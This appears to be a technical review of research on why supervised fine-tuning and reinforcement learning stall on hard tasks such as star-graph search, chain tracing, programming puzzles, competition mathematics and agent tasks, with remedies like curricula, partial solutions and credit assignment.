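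A star graph has a centre with several separate paths leading out of it. Its degree is the number of paths, and its length is the number of nodes on each path, counting the centre. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) gave models a star graph as a list of edges in random order, followed by the centre and the end node of one path. The models had to write the path between those two nodes.

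In a graph with centre 3 and the edges 8→1, 3→6, 6→5 and 3→8, the path from the centre to goal node 1 is 3, 8, 1. Two edges leave the centre, and choosing the right one requires finding where each path ends. Working backwards involves no choice, because only 8 leads to 1 and only 3 leads to 8. The easy solution is therefore to trace the path back from the goal and write it in reverse.

Next-token training steers models away from this solution. Under teacher forcing, the model sees the correct node, 8, before it predicts the next one, so it can find the edge that starts at 8 and copy the other end. This lookup works for every node except the one right after the centre. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's cues.

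A full path, read backwards, shows every step of the right method. But once the model can predict the later nodes by lookup, only the first node after the centre is left to train it in the whole backward search. One wrong step in that search makes the predicted node wrong, so a method that is mostly right scores no better than a guess. If each of nine steps had ten candidate operations, there would be a billion combinations to try. Learning parity without the intermediate steps is the same kind of problem.

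Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer and a Mamba model (a recurrent architecture) from scratch, and fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model. Each model trained on 200,000 examples until it fitted them perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, with degree $d$, the models found the right path about once in $d$ attempts, as they would by picking a path at random. They had learned to follow edges but not to choose the right one at the centre. When the researchers forced a model to start with a random neighbour of the centre, it nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not the goal was there.

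Accuracy per node hides this failure. At degree 5 and length 5, a model with the lookup always predicts three of the four nodes after the centre correctly and predicts the other correctly a fifth of the time. It therefore gets 80% of the nodes right on average, but only 20% of the complete paths.

The lookup fits any number of examples, so the failure is not due to a shortage of them in the usual sense. With the same 200,000 examples, even models trained from scratch solved the task when the answers were reversed, so that the path ran from the goal to the centre. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) likewise attributes the failure to optimisation under the next-token objective, not a lack of data.

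Other changes to the training objective also help, but less reliably. Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the earlier nodes with a dummy token, which made the lookup impossible. In most settings, the models then failed to fit even the training set. On some easier graphs they learned the task, and they learned the nodes nearest the goal first, as we would expect if they were working backwards. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) trained models on the order in which later tokens appear. These models reached perfect accuracy at degree 5 and length 5, where models trained to predict several tokens at once failed.

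None of this proves that next-token training could never learn the task, since the first node still provides some training signal. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) left open whether it could.

The result is weaker evidence about SFT on full demonstrations, because these examples contained only the answer. A demonstration that included the backward path before the answer would make every step a lookup. Bachmann and Nagarajan similarly explain that their result does not contradict the theorems on written steps, because the model needs a chain of thought before the first node and their training data did not provide one.

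### Star graphs with no rewards at all

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh used the same graphs to test RL. Their model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, could reason before answering and earned a reward only for the exact path. At degree 3 and length 3, it succeeded about 20% of the time at the start of training, and RL solved the task. At degree 10 and length 10, it never earned a reward during training.

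A score of zero is surprisingly low, because a model that picked a path at random and followed it correctly would succeed 10% of the time, and 41% of its groups of five rollouts would contain a success. The base model must therefore have had trouble with something more basic than choosing a path, such as following nine edges in a row without a mistake. Next-token training teaches that skill well, so the two methods probably failed on the same kind of graph for opposite reasons.

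Supervised fine-tuning followed by RL might not be enough if the model still answered without reasoning. After fine-tuning on answers alone, the model would earn a reward on one attempt in ten at degree 10, so RL would have plenty of successes. But each reward would indicate only whether the first node was right, and the training examples had already provided that information. Neither study tried this combination.

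Prakash and Buvanesh also tested three methods that their inventors had designed for sparse rewards. VinePPO gives credit to individual steps. It splits a rollout into steps $y_1, \ldots, y_n$ and estimates the value $V$ of each partial output by letting the model finish it several times and counting the successes. The credit for step $i$ is the change in value:

$$A_i = V(y_1, \ldots, y_i) - V(y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

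Here the model finished each partial output three times. A step's reward is the difference between the success rates before and after it, so if all six attempts fail, the reward is $0 - 0 = 0$.

Rewarding Progress works in a similar way but has a separate model, the prover, finish the partial outputs. When the prover was the base model, with the best of its four attempts counted, every step again received zero credit. Prakash and Buvanesh then tried provers that could solve 65% or 85% of the hard graphs. About half of the steps received non-zero credit with the weaker prover and about 60% with the stronger one, but training still failed, and many outputs degenerated into repeated characters. They suspect that the provers behaved too differently from the model being trained. A step that helps a strong prover may be useless to a model that cannot continue from it.

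Neither method checks individual steps, whereas a process reward would. A short program could check the model's work after every node, and a guessing model would pass the first check fairly often. Prakash and Buvanesh did not test such a reward, so their result does not conflict with the theorem on process rewards.

The third method encourages varied outputs by training for at least one success in $N$ attempts. It puts more weight on problems the model usually fails. When the model always fails, the penalties on wrong outputs become very large, and here they also drove the model to repeat characters. A stronger pull towards the base model prevented this, but the model still didn't learn. The method failed even at degree 5 and length 5, which ordinary RL could solve.

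Ordinary RL reached about 85% on the hard graphs once half of the training set consisted of graphs with degree 5 and length 5. The prover, trained only on the easier graphs, had reached 65%, so most of the skill carried over without training on the hard graphs.

Two other kinds of easy graph did not help. With degree 2 and length 5, the model learned to try two branches and then answer, which rarely works when there are ten branches. With degree 5 and length 2, every path is a single edge, so the model learned to look up the answer and never learned to backtrack. In both cases, the average training reward levelled off at about 0.5 because the model solved the easy half of the mixture and none of the hard half. Mixing all three easy kinds with the hard graphs did work, so the two unhelpful kinds did not prevent the model from learning.

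Prakash and Buvanesh left out SFT to isolate the problem of zero rewards. They also used only one model and limited each run to 1,000 updates or 24 hours (about five times as long for the two slower step-credit methods). Their experiment therefore shows RL failing without demonstrations, but it did not test whether a few demonstrations with reasoning would have been enough.

### Tracing a chain to its end

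An RL run can also stall when rewards are common. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, analyse a task with two separate chains of $n$ nodes each. The prompt lists the edges of both chains and names a starting node. The model writes one node after another until it reaches the end of either chain, and it earns a reward if that chain contains the starting node. They study only RL with this outcome reward, not SFT.

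A guess is right half the time. The difficulty is that a model at the start of training sometimes jumps to an unrelated node, and after such a jump it is equally likely to finish at either end. If $h$ is the probability of at least one jump and $\bar{S}$ is the chance of a reward without one, the overall chance of a reward is

$$S = (1-h)\,\bar{S} + \tfrac{1}{2}h$$

Suppose a model jumps 10% of the time at each step and otherwise moves forward. From five steps away, it avoids jumping in 59% of attempts and earns a reward in 80%. From 100 steps away, it almost always jumps and earns a reward in 50.001%. Raising the chance of a forward step from 90% to 91% adds 1.7 percentage points to the average reward from five steps away but only 0.003 from 100, so only short examples noticeably reward moving forward more often.

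Ran-Milo and colleagues prove a theorem for each situation. Suppose a share $c$ of the training examples starts within some fixed distance of the end, however long the chains are. Then the model learns to take a forward step with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, from any starting point, within a training time of order

$$\frac{n^2}{c\,\varepsilon^2}$$

It can then trace chains much longer than the short examples it learned from. But if every example starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end, the probabilities of the model's outputs remain within $\varepsilon$ of their starting values until a time of

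$$\varepsilon^2 e^{\kappa n}$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant that does not depend on $n$. Doubling the chain length multiplies the first time by four, while it squares the exponential factor in the second.

The theorems assume exact average gradients, which amounts to unlimited rollouts at every update. In the second theorem, the gradient is tiny even when the learner measures it perfectly, so the result is not about sample complexity. With limited rollouts, random error would probably hide the gradient altogether.

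Other assumptions are more restrictive. The model is a simplified single-layer transformer, only its attention weights are trained, and it starts with a slight bias toward moving forward rather than backward. The positive theorem also excludes examples of intermediate length, a restriction that Ran-Milo and colleagues attribute to their method of proof. The same pattern persisted in their experiments with small transformers, without most of these simplifications.

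They then ran RL on language models with a harder version of the task. Each problem was a set of equations that defined variables in terms of one another, and the model had to find the value of one variable. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 52.9% of new problems at difficulty 15 after training only on problems of that difficulty, and 96.2% after training on a mixture of difficulties from 1 to 15. It still solved 91.6% when the training mixture stopped at difficulty 10.

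A second model, which had learned from written solutions to simpler problems, showed the same ordering. At difficulty 20, it solved 43.2% of problems after training on that level alone and 84.8% after training on the full mixture. Easy problems still helped when the researchers held constant the number of difficulty levels, the share of the hardest problems and the amount of training, so variety does not fully explain the improvement. But training on only very simple problems did not carry over to the hard ones.

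Even the weaker run reached 52.9% accuracy, so rewards were common. The experiment therefore shows neither zero reward nor the almost complete lack of progress that the theorem describes.

RL can fail on a chain that SFT learns easily. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* covers problems in which a sequence of operations changes a state and the reward depends on the final state. Beyond a critical number of steps, the RL gradient at the start of training becomes exponentially small. The paper proves that SFT, which trains on every intermediate state, can learn longer sequences. The model in the proof can already carry out each operation and only has to learn which one comes next, whereas on the chain-of-parities task SFT also has to teach the operation.

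### Programs for a puzzle factory

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues turned Manufactoria, an online game from 2010, into a small programming language. Each robot in the game carries a strip of coloured tape, and a program has to accept or reject it. One type of instruction removes the colour at the front of the tape and branches on it, and the other adds a colour at the end. The researchers invented the syntax and the puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions in pretraining.

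In one family of puzzles, the task is to write a program that accepts a tape if it contains a given sequence, such as blue, red, red, red. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had a pass@128 of 0% on these puzzles. In one failed attempt, its program tracked how much of the sequence had appeared but rejected the tape at the first wrong colour, when it should have kept looking. The program also left out the names of the instructions. After training, the model wrote a program that returns to the right earlier point whenever a match breaks off.

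Ordinary RL, which rewarded a program only for passing every test, made no progress. When the reward was instead the share of tests passed, it levelled off after about 100 updates, while fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every test. Partial credit can be misleading here because a program that rejects every robot passes all the tests in which rejection is correct.

From that point, training went back to rewarding only full passes. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 updates, then rose abruptly, and the trained model solved essentially all of the test problems.

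Qwen probably wrote a fair number of correct programs during the long plateau. Each update used 768 rollouts, so 450 updates produced about 346,000. At a success rate of 0.01%, about 35 of these would be correct, and at 1% about 3,500. On the chain-of-parities task, a model that guessed would have succeeded a few dozen to a few hundred times, yet the reward never rose. One plausible reason for the difference is that a correct program shows a strategy that works for any sequence of colours, while a correct string of bits is only one more example of a hidden rule. Qwen had also probably seen the general method of pattern matching during pretraining, though not in this language.

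Two additions to training shortened the plateau, so the jump came earlier. One was to add the model's earlier correct solutions to the new rollouts when a puzzle came up again. The other was to show the model which tests its program had failed and let it continue. However, reusing old solutions slowed the final improvement, and adding feedback made training less stable.

A curriculum could replace partial credit, but only with the right intermediate puzzles. The model first trained on three basic families, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. It almost completely mastered the target family after training on pattern-matching puzzles, but not after training on puzzles that treated the tape as a binary number and compared it with a threshold.

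Sun and colleagues did not try SFT, so Manufactoria provides evidence only about RL. Demonstrations would be easy to produce for this family, because a textbook construction gives a correct program for any sequence. A few hundred might well be enough for SFT to work.

Partial credit did not help on every family of puzzles. Some puzzles require a program to put given colours at the front of the tape. Because the program can add colours only at the end, it has to move the existing ones behind the new ones. On these puzzles, the share of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off, and no program passed every test. None of the four models tested in 2025, including GPT-5, could solve the hardest families, which include adding 8 to a binary number. Those scores are more than a year old and are weak evidence of what current models can do.

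### What the successful remedies share

Adding easier graphs, adding shorter chains and giving credit for individual tests all left the RL algorithm unchanged. Each made some of the model's early outputs earn different rewards from others, and these differences guided the model towards the full solution. None of the three needed demonstrations, unlike training on partial solutions.

Frequent rewards were not enough for a model to learn the hard task. Graphs of degree 2 were easy to solve, but they did not require a model to search many branches, and graphs of length 2 did not require it to follow a path. Graphs of degree 5 and length 5 required both, on a smaller scale. In Manufactoria, the pattern puzzles, unlike the number puzzles, required the same kind of program as the target family. Easier training tasks seem to help when the simplest way to solve them also works on the hard task.

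The researchers explained these cases after seeing the results, and picking the right easy problems beforehand is much harder. Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including every difficulty available, which worked for their graphs. But gaps in a mixture can still hold up learning. In the multiplication experiments of *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, widely spaced digit lengths caused plateaus, some of which never ended.

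Training on a range of lengths might also work on the chain-of-parities. At length 4, a guess succeeds once in 16 attempts, so about 40% of groups of eight rollouts would contain a success. The rule and the copying shortcut are the same at every length. A model trained on short chains would have to look further back for the input bits on longer ones, but chains of length 5, 6 and 7 might let it adjust gradually. The experiment by Amani and colleagues therefore does not show whether RL needs partial solutions or would learn just as well from a range of lengths.

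### Tasks that a model cannot represent

A model can represent a task if some setting of its parameters solves it, whether or not training can find that setting. If no such setting exists, more demonstrations and better rewards won't help, and the only options are to change the architecture or the form of the output. A failed training run looks the same whether the setting doesn't exist or training didn't find it.

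Chain tracing can fail because the model cannot represent a solution or because training does not find one. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the task for every chain length if it must answer immediately, assuming limited numerical precision and a widely believed conjecture about circuits. The same limit holds if the model may write a fixed number of steps before answering. If it may write as many steps as the chain requires, a single layer is enough, so when training without short examples fails, it is because training does not find a solution the model can represent.

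The impossibility result applies to chains of unlimited length. A deep enough network could trace a chain of any fixed length internally, so we cannot tell from the theorem whether a given language model can handle a chain of 10 or 20 nodes without writing out the intermediate steps.

For star graphs, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* cites an earlier proof that standard transformers can express the solution. The experiments that hid earlier nodes support this on small graphs, since the same networks learned to write the path in the original order. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that this method did not work consistently, but regards it as further evidence that the training procedure was at fault.

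A single success under different training shows that a model can represent the solution. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved the large star graphs after training on a better mixture, and the 4-billion-parameter one wrote correct factory programs after training with partial credit. Llama 3.2 1B learned the chain-of-parities task with partial solutions, although possibly only through the shortcut. No run in the Manufactoria study shows whether the 4-billion-parameter model can represent solutions to the puzzles about adding colours to the front of the tape. GPT-5 had some success on puzzles at that level, but this does not show that the Qwen model can represent the solutions.

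Earlier training can also change what a network can learn next. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) trained a model with RL on mathematics, then on a fact-checking task. Accuracy on the new task fell to about 0% within 40 updates and stayed there until the run ended at 400. The model learned the fact-checking task without the earlier RL. It learned it nearly as well after a different form of mathematics training, which improved the prompts alongside the parameters and kept the model closer to its starting point. All three runs used the same architecture, so the failure came from the parameters the model had when RL on fact-checking began.

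## Hard mathematics and agent tasks

Researchers usually call a competition problem or a software bug hard if a model has failed it many times in a row, because they can't calculate the odds of guessing a correct solution as they can for a chain of parities. The model has also been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code before the experiment. SFT and RL both do poorly on some of these tasks, but they rarely fail as completely as on the chain of parities, and sometimes they fail for other reasons.

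### A thousand long solutions and a small model

Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a public set of 1,000 difficult questions, each with a long reasoning trace and a shorter final solution from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the average, in percent, of seven scores on four sets of competition-level problems.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| SFT on the reasoning traces | 16.6 |
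| SFT on the final solutions | 16.3 |
| RL | 24.5 |
| SFT on the final solutions, then RL | 17.4 |
| R3 (partial solutions of mixed lengths) | 26.6 |
| Supervised reinforcement learning (SRL) | 27.6 |
| SRL, then RL | 28.3 |

On the chain-of-parities, SFT apparently failed to teach the model a new rule, but here it made the model lose about a third of what it could already do. Deng and colleagues think the model overfitted to long, complex solutions. But the shorter final solutions harmed performance just as much, so length can't be the whole explanation. They also cite work in which small sets of good solutions were enough, including the paper that introduced this dataset, so the result may depend on the model as much as on the data. Because the model had already learned mathematics in pretraining, the experiment doesn't show how many examples the task requires.

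SRL, their alternative, divides each R1 solution into its numbered steps. The model sees the problem and the first few steps, reasons in its own words, and then writes the next step. Its reward is the similarity between that step and R1's:

$$R = \frac{2M}{T}$$

Here $T$ is the combined length of the two texts and $M$ is the total length of the passages they share in the same order. If both steps are 100 characters long and 80 characters match, the reward is 0.8. The reward does not depend on the model's reasoning, which can take any form.

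Several wrong attempts will usually get different rewards, so the model can learn from a group of attempts that would all score zero under an outcome reward. But the reward measures wording rather than correctness, so a valid step that R1 did not take can score badly.

The gains were modest. Deng and colleagues report an average of 27.6 for SRL, but the seven scores they list for it average 26.9, barely above R3. Without discarding groups with nearly equal rewards, SRL averaged 24.7, about the same as the untrained model. Scoring whole solutions instead of individual steps gave 25.9. With a 3-billion-parameter model, RL raised the average from 16.4 to 17.7, and SRL followed by RL raised it to 19.5.

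SRL helped more with software repair. Deng and colleagues turned 5,000 successful runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet into 134,000 single-step examples and trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on them. When given the files to edit, the model fixed 14.8% of the bugs in SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of real programming issues, up from 5.8% before training. SWE-Gym-7B, which another team trained with SFT from the same starting model, fixed 8.4%. This is only a loose comparison of the methods, because the two models learned from different data.

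### What a run of failures can hide

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, it fails $n$ independent attempts in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still plausible after $n$ failures:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The success rate could still be as high as 31% after 8 failures, 4.6% after 64, 2.3% after 128 and 0.6% after 512. The approximation $3/n$ is poor for small $n$. Showing that a rate is as low as 1 in 65,536, the odds on the 16-step chain-of-parities, would take nearly 200,000 failures in a row.

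Screening many problems adds a further bias, because some will look impossible by chance. If a model solves each of 10,000 problems 2% of the time, it would fail all 128 attempts on about 750 of them.

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) selected mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. When they tested the model on these problems again, its pass@1 was 0.57% and its pass@16 was 7.42%. At that pass@1, eight rollouts on each of their 256 problems would contain about 12 successes. RL therefore had successes to learn from, and it raised pass@1 on these problems to 13.6%.

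*Reuse your FLOPs* uses a stricter test. It takes 1,000 problems on which a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had learned to write long chains of thought had a pass@512 of zero. The researchers then kept sampling from the same model until it had answered every problem correctly at least once. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, but the model's probability of success was above zero on every problem.

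### Gains from partial solutions

Both papers appeared in January 2026 and train the model on partial solutions. AdaBack had already done this, with mostly small gains on school mathematics. Neither of the 2026 methods adjusts the length of the partial solution during training.

For POPE, Qu and colleagues took a human-written or other reference solution to each hard problem and tried several evenly spaced portions of it. They kept the shortest portion that let the model solve the problem at least once. If none worked, they used a random portion shorter than a quarter of the solution. Half the training prompts included the partial solution and an instruction to build on it, and the other half contained only the problem. The table gives accuracy in percent when the model is given no partial solution. AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and HMMT is a harder student tournament.

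| Training | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| RL | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| POPE | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| SFT on full solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 33.9 | 24.5 |
| SFT on partial solutions completed by the model | 5.1 | 24.5 | 38.1 | 30.1 |

On the hard set, POPE beat RL by only two points at pass@1 but by almost ten at pass@16. But the model was trained on these same problems, so it may have improved partly by remembering answers. Competition results are better evidence of general skill. On HMMT, RL raised the untrained model's score by two points and POPE raised it by almost nine.

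The paper is inconsistent about whether the two SFT rows include RL afterwards. In a separate run, Qu and colleagues applied RL after SFT on the completed partial solutions, and the model solved far fewer hard problems than with POPE. They attribute this to the model producing nearly identical attempts after SFT, so that it rarely found a new approach. On the chain-of-parities, by contrast, RL after SFT failed because the model was still guessing after SFT.

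Encouraging variety directly did not work either. Qu and colleagues tried rewarding less predictable word choices and allowing larger updates on rare successes. Both methods made the model's outputs increasingly random, and the model did not solve noticeably more hard problems. Training directly for pass@k did worse than ordinary RL.

PrefixRL, the method in *Reuse your FLOPs*, takes its partial solutions from the model's own rare successes, so it needs no expert. The researchers cut each successful chain of thought at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length. They trained on the resulting 3,000 prompts together with the 1,000 original problems.

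With the same amount of computing, PrefixRL was more accurate on the original problems than the best alternative, by 45 percentage points for Llama and 30 for Qwen3-4B. The best alternative was SFT on the same successful solutions, followed by RL. PrefixRL matched that method's reward with half the computing, even counting the computing used to find the solutions. On AIME 2025, which was not used in training, the Llama model scored 12 points higher with PrefixRL than with SFT followed by RL.

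In this experiment, SFT again reduced the variety of the model's outputs, even though the model had written the demonstrations itself. An unfamiliar style therefore can't be the only reason SFT interferes with later RL. Training on a small set of solutions can evidently narrow a model's behaviour even when the model could have written each solution itself.

*Reuse your FLOPs* also proves an upper bound on the number of updates PrefixRL needs. The bound grows only logarithmically with $R$, the maximum number of attempts it took to find a solution to any problem. Raising $R$ from a thousand to a million would only double the bound, but finding the solutions could still take a million attempts per problem. The theorem assumes that the model can reproduce the given solutions exactly, and it covers only accuracy on the training problems, so it does not guarantee improvement on new ones.

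### Why the skill carries over to the full problem

Qu and colleagues explain the transfer using a problem whose solution needs an unusual idea followed by a long calculation. When the model is given the idea, it learns to complete the calculation. When it later attempts the full problem, it only has to find the idea. Before this training, it might have found the idea occasionally but then made a mistake in the calculation and earned no reward.

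Models that write long chains of thought also tend to restate and recheck what they are given, so they practise early parts of the solution even though the prompt already contains them.

To test this, Qu and colleagues changed the instruction to tell the model not to repeat or refer to the partial solution. Accuracy with a partial solution rose, but pass@32 on the full problems fell. This supports the explanation, since the model got better at finishing solutions but learned less about starting them.

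In one experiment in *Reuse your FLOPs*, the model trained only on prompts with partial solutions. Its accuracy rose first with partial solutions of the lengths used in training, then with shorter ones, and eventually with none. Training with only very long partial solutions also helped eventually, but took more updates.

The model did more than memorise the approach it was shown. On one problem, more than half of the partial solutions mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first the model used it in almost 90% of its continuations. During training it used this theorem less and turned to a different one that had appeared in under 2% of its attempts. The same shift occurred when it attempted the problem without a partial solution. The researchers suggest that the model uses the same internal representations with and without a partial solution, so learning on one kind of prompt changes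 its behaviour on the other.

They also trained the model to solve one problem with the solution to a related problem in the prompt. It reached a pass@4 of 63% on the first problem and 60% on the related one, which it had seen only as an example. RL on the first problem alone reached 18%. An unrelated example did not give this benefit. The experiment used only three problems, so it shows that the effect can occur but gives only a rough estimate of its size.

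### When easy problems hold back hard ones

On star graphs, adding easier graphs let RL solve hard ones on which the model had never earned a reward. Qu and colleagues found the opposite effect on mathematics. Adding 256 problems that the model solved about 30% of the time lowered its pass@1 on the hard set from 13.6% to 8.2%. With about 1,000 easy problems, it fell to 2.2%.

They attribute this to ray interference, a tendency of RL to keep improving where it already earns rewards, which hinders progress on everything else. By a rough calculation, with eight rollouts per problem, about 94% of the groups on the easy problems contain both successes and failures, compared with about 4% on the hard ones. In an equal mixture of easy and hard problems, the easy ones therefore supply around 95% of the groups that produce an update at first.

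Star graphs must have had a similar imbalance, so this alone can't explain the different results. The most likely difference is how much the easy and hard tasks have in common. One search procedure solves star graphs of every size, while two competition problems may need quite different ideas. In a test with one easy and one hard problem, Qu and colleagues found that an unrelated easy problem greatly slowed learning on the hard one. A related problem of the same difficulty did much less harm. (The paper's descriptions conflict on whether it helped slightly or still slowed learning.)

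Another difference is that RL earned no rewards when trained on the hard star graphs alone, so adding easier graphs could not hurt its performance. On the mathematics problems, RL was already making progress, which easy problems could disrupt.

Adding easy problems lowered accuracy on the hard set but raised it on AIME, from 49.6% to 57.2% with 256 easy problems and to 61.9% with 1,000. The model learned useful mathematics from them, but not how to solve the problems in the hard set. With 1,000 easy problems, only about a fifth of the prompts were hard, which would slow progress on the hard set. But POPE still reached 14.0% on the hard set with the same number of easy problems, so less practice on hard problems is not the main reason accuracy fell to 2.2%.

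### A solved subproblem in the prompt

A model may fail a problem because it lacks a skill or because it fails to use one it has. Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MagicBeanStalk* on 98 mathematics problems that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had failed in every sampled attempt without running out of tokens. At least one of five other leading models had solved each problem, so none was an open problem in mathematics.

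A stronger model wrote a simpler problem that used some of the same steps, and the researchers put that problem's worked solution in the prompt. Average accuracy on the original problems rose from 0% to 46.9%, and gpt-oss-120b solved 78 of the 98 problems at least once.

The starting figure of 0% partly reflects how the researchers chose the problems, and they did not rerun the same 98 problems without the subproblem. A separate check suggests this selection bias is small. On about 1,250 problems that the model had failed eight times, fresh attempts succeeded 1.7% of the time and solved 9.5% of the problems at least once.

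A more serious limitation is that the subproblem contains information from the solution. Another model checked that it did not give the solution away, but the choice of subproblem still reveals which technique to use. gpt-oss-120b then had to adapt that technique and do the rest itself. For many of these problems, it apparently had most of the necessary skills and needed help choosing among them, whereas a model that is guessing on the chain-of-parities has no such skills.

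Lu and colleagues then used subproblems to build new training problems that the model solved some of the time. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, RL on these problems raised the model's average on eight mathematics benchmarks from 61.2% to 69.8%. With 32,000 tokens, the gain was only 1.5 points, so much of the improvement probably came from finishing sooner. Of the roughly 1,250 problems the original model had failed, the trained model solved 25.0% at least once, while the original model solved 9.5% in fresh attempts.

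### An action the agent never tries

For agents, a single missing action can make success impossible. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) designed a task in which an agent has to edit a protected file. The edit takes effect only if the agent has already consulted a separate access-control file and asked for permission. If the agent skips either step, the computer reports success but leaves the protected file unchanged.

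The base model never read the access-control file, even when the prompt stated the rule. Ordinary RL ended with no successes, as did DAPO, which resamples when every attempt in a group fails, and a method that gave credit for reading the file and requesting access. None of these methods could reinforce an action the model never took. Adding one demonstration to training raised the success rate on new versions of the task to 100%.

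RL fails on this task, but imitation does not. The missing behaviour is simple, and one demonstration makes it obvious, whereas a demonstration of the chain-of-parities task does not reveal the rule. Li and Shi added the demonstration during RL, so they did not test SFT alone, but they did not need many examples.

Partial credit can fail for the same reason. In software repair, the natural measure of partial credit is the share of failing tests that the agent fixes. Two-thirds of the 48 bugs that Li and Shi examined had only one failing test, so for those bugs partial credit was no different from an outcome reward. On the rest, a 30-billion-parameter model made 156 attempts without fixing any of the failing tests.

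A proof checker counts the goals that remain to be proved, so a model can get partial credit each time it reduces that number. With this reward, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 90% success on a set of algebra theorems in 4.4 training iterations on average, compared with 7.0 when only complete proofs were rewarded. The model eventually solved practically all the theorems with either reward, so partial credit made learning faster but was not essential.

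Li and Shi also rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for good habits in software repair, such as running tests after an edit. The model ran tests and edited files several times as often, but still fixed essentially no bugs. A group of attempts that all fail can therefore provide plenty of feedback without leading the model to a solution.

### Household tasks with no initial success

*Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. The model made 64 attempts at each of 128 held-out tasks and failed every attempt at 40 of them.

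After 150 updates of ordinary RL on other tasks, the model succeeded in 38.1% of its attempts at these 40 tasks. With TriGRPO, the method Zhao and colleagues propose, it succeeded in 70.6%. With four attempts per task, it solved 27 of the 40 at least once after ordinary RL, and 36 after TriGRPO.

TriGRPO reuses successes from the current round of training. If one attempt has succeeded and another at the same task reaches the same situation but chooses a different action, TriGRPO starts a new branch with the action that worked. It also compares each result with past results on similar tasks, so even a group of identical failures produces an update. This comparison seems to matter more than the credit for branches, since removing it lowered success across all 128 tasks from 93.8% to 81.9%, whereas removing the credit lowered it only to 89.8%.

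The model initially failed all 40 tasks, but RL still worked because the model could earn rewards on the training tasks and apply what it learned. Many household chores share steps such as finding, carrying and heating things, which makes them more like the star graphs than the mixture of unrelated mathematics problems. TriGRPO would be less useful on the protected-file task, where the model has no successful action to reuse. Zhao and colleagues did not compare TriGRPO with SFT, so their ALFWorld results show how RL can overcome apparent failure, but not whether demonstrations would have done so more efficiently.

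### Hard for which model?

The same problem can be hard for one model and easy for another. Lu and colleagues took 15,470 problems that GPT-5-nano did not solve every time and sorted them by whether a model solved them in all, some or none of eight attempts. When they switched to gpt-oss-120b, 32.3% of the problems changed category. Raising that model's token limit from 16,000 to 64,000 cut the share it never solved from 33.1% to 10.6%, so it had evidently failed many problems because it ran out of tokens.

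In a larger collection of about 78,000 public problems, gpt-oss-120b with a limit of 32,000 tokens solved over 80% of the problems on every attempt and failed every attempt on only 6.3%. A collection that once provided plenty of difficult training problems can therefore become mostly too easy for a newer model.

Most of the other models in these experiments have between 3 and 8 billion parameters and are much weaker than the leading systems of late 2026, so the reported success rates do not apply to those systems. A leading model may solve every problem in POPE's hard set on the first attempt and still face the same difficulty on problems at the limit of its ability, where reference solutions are scarcer and answers are harder to check.
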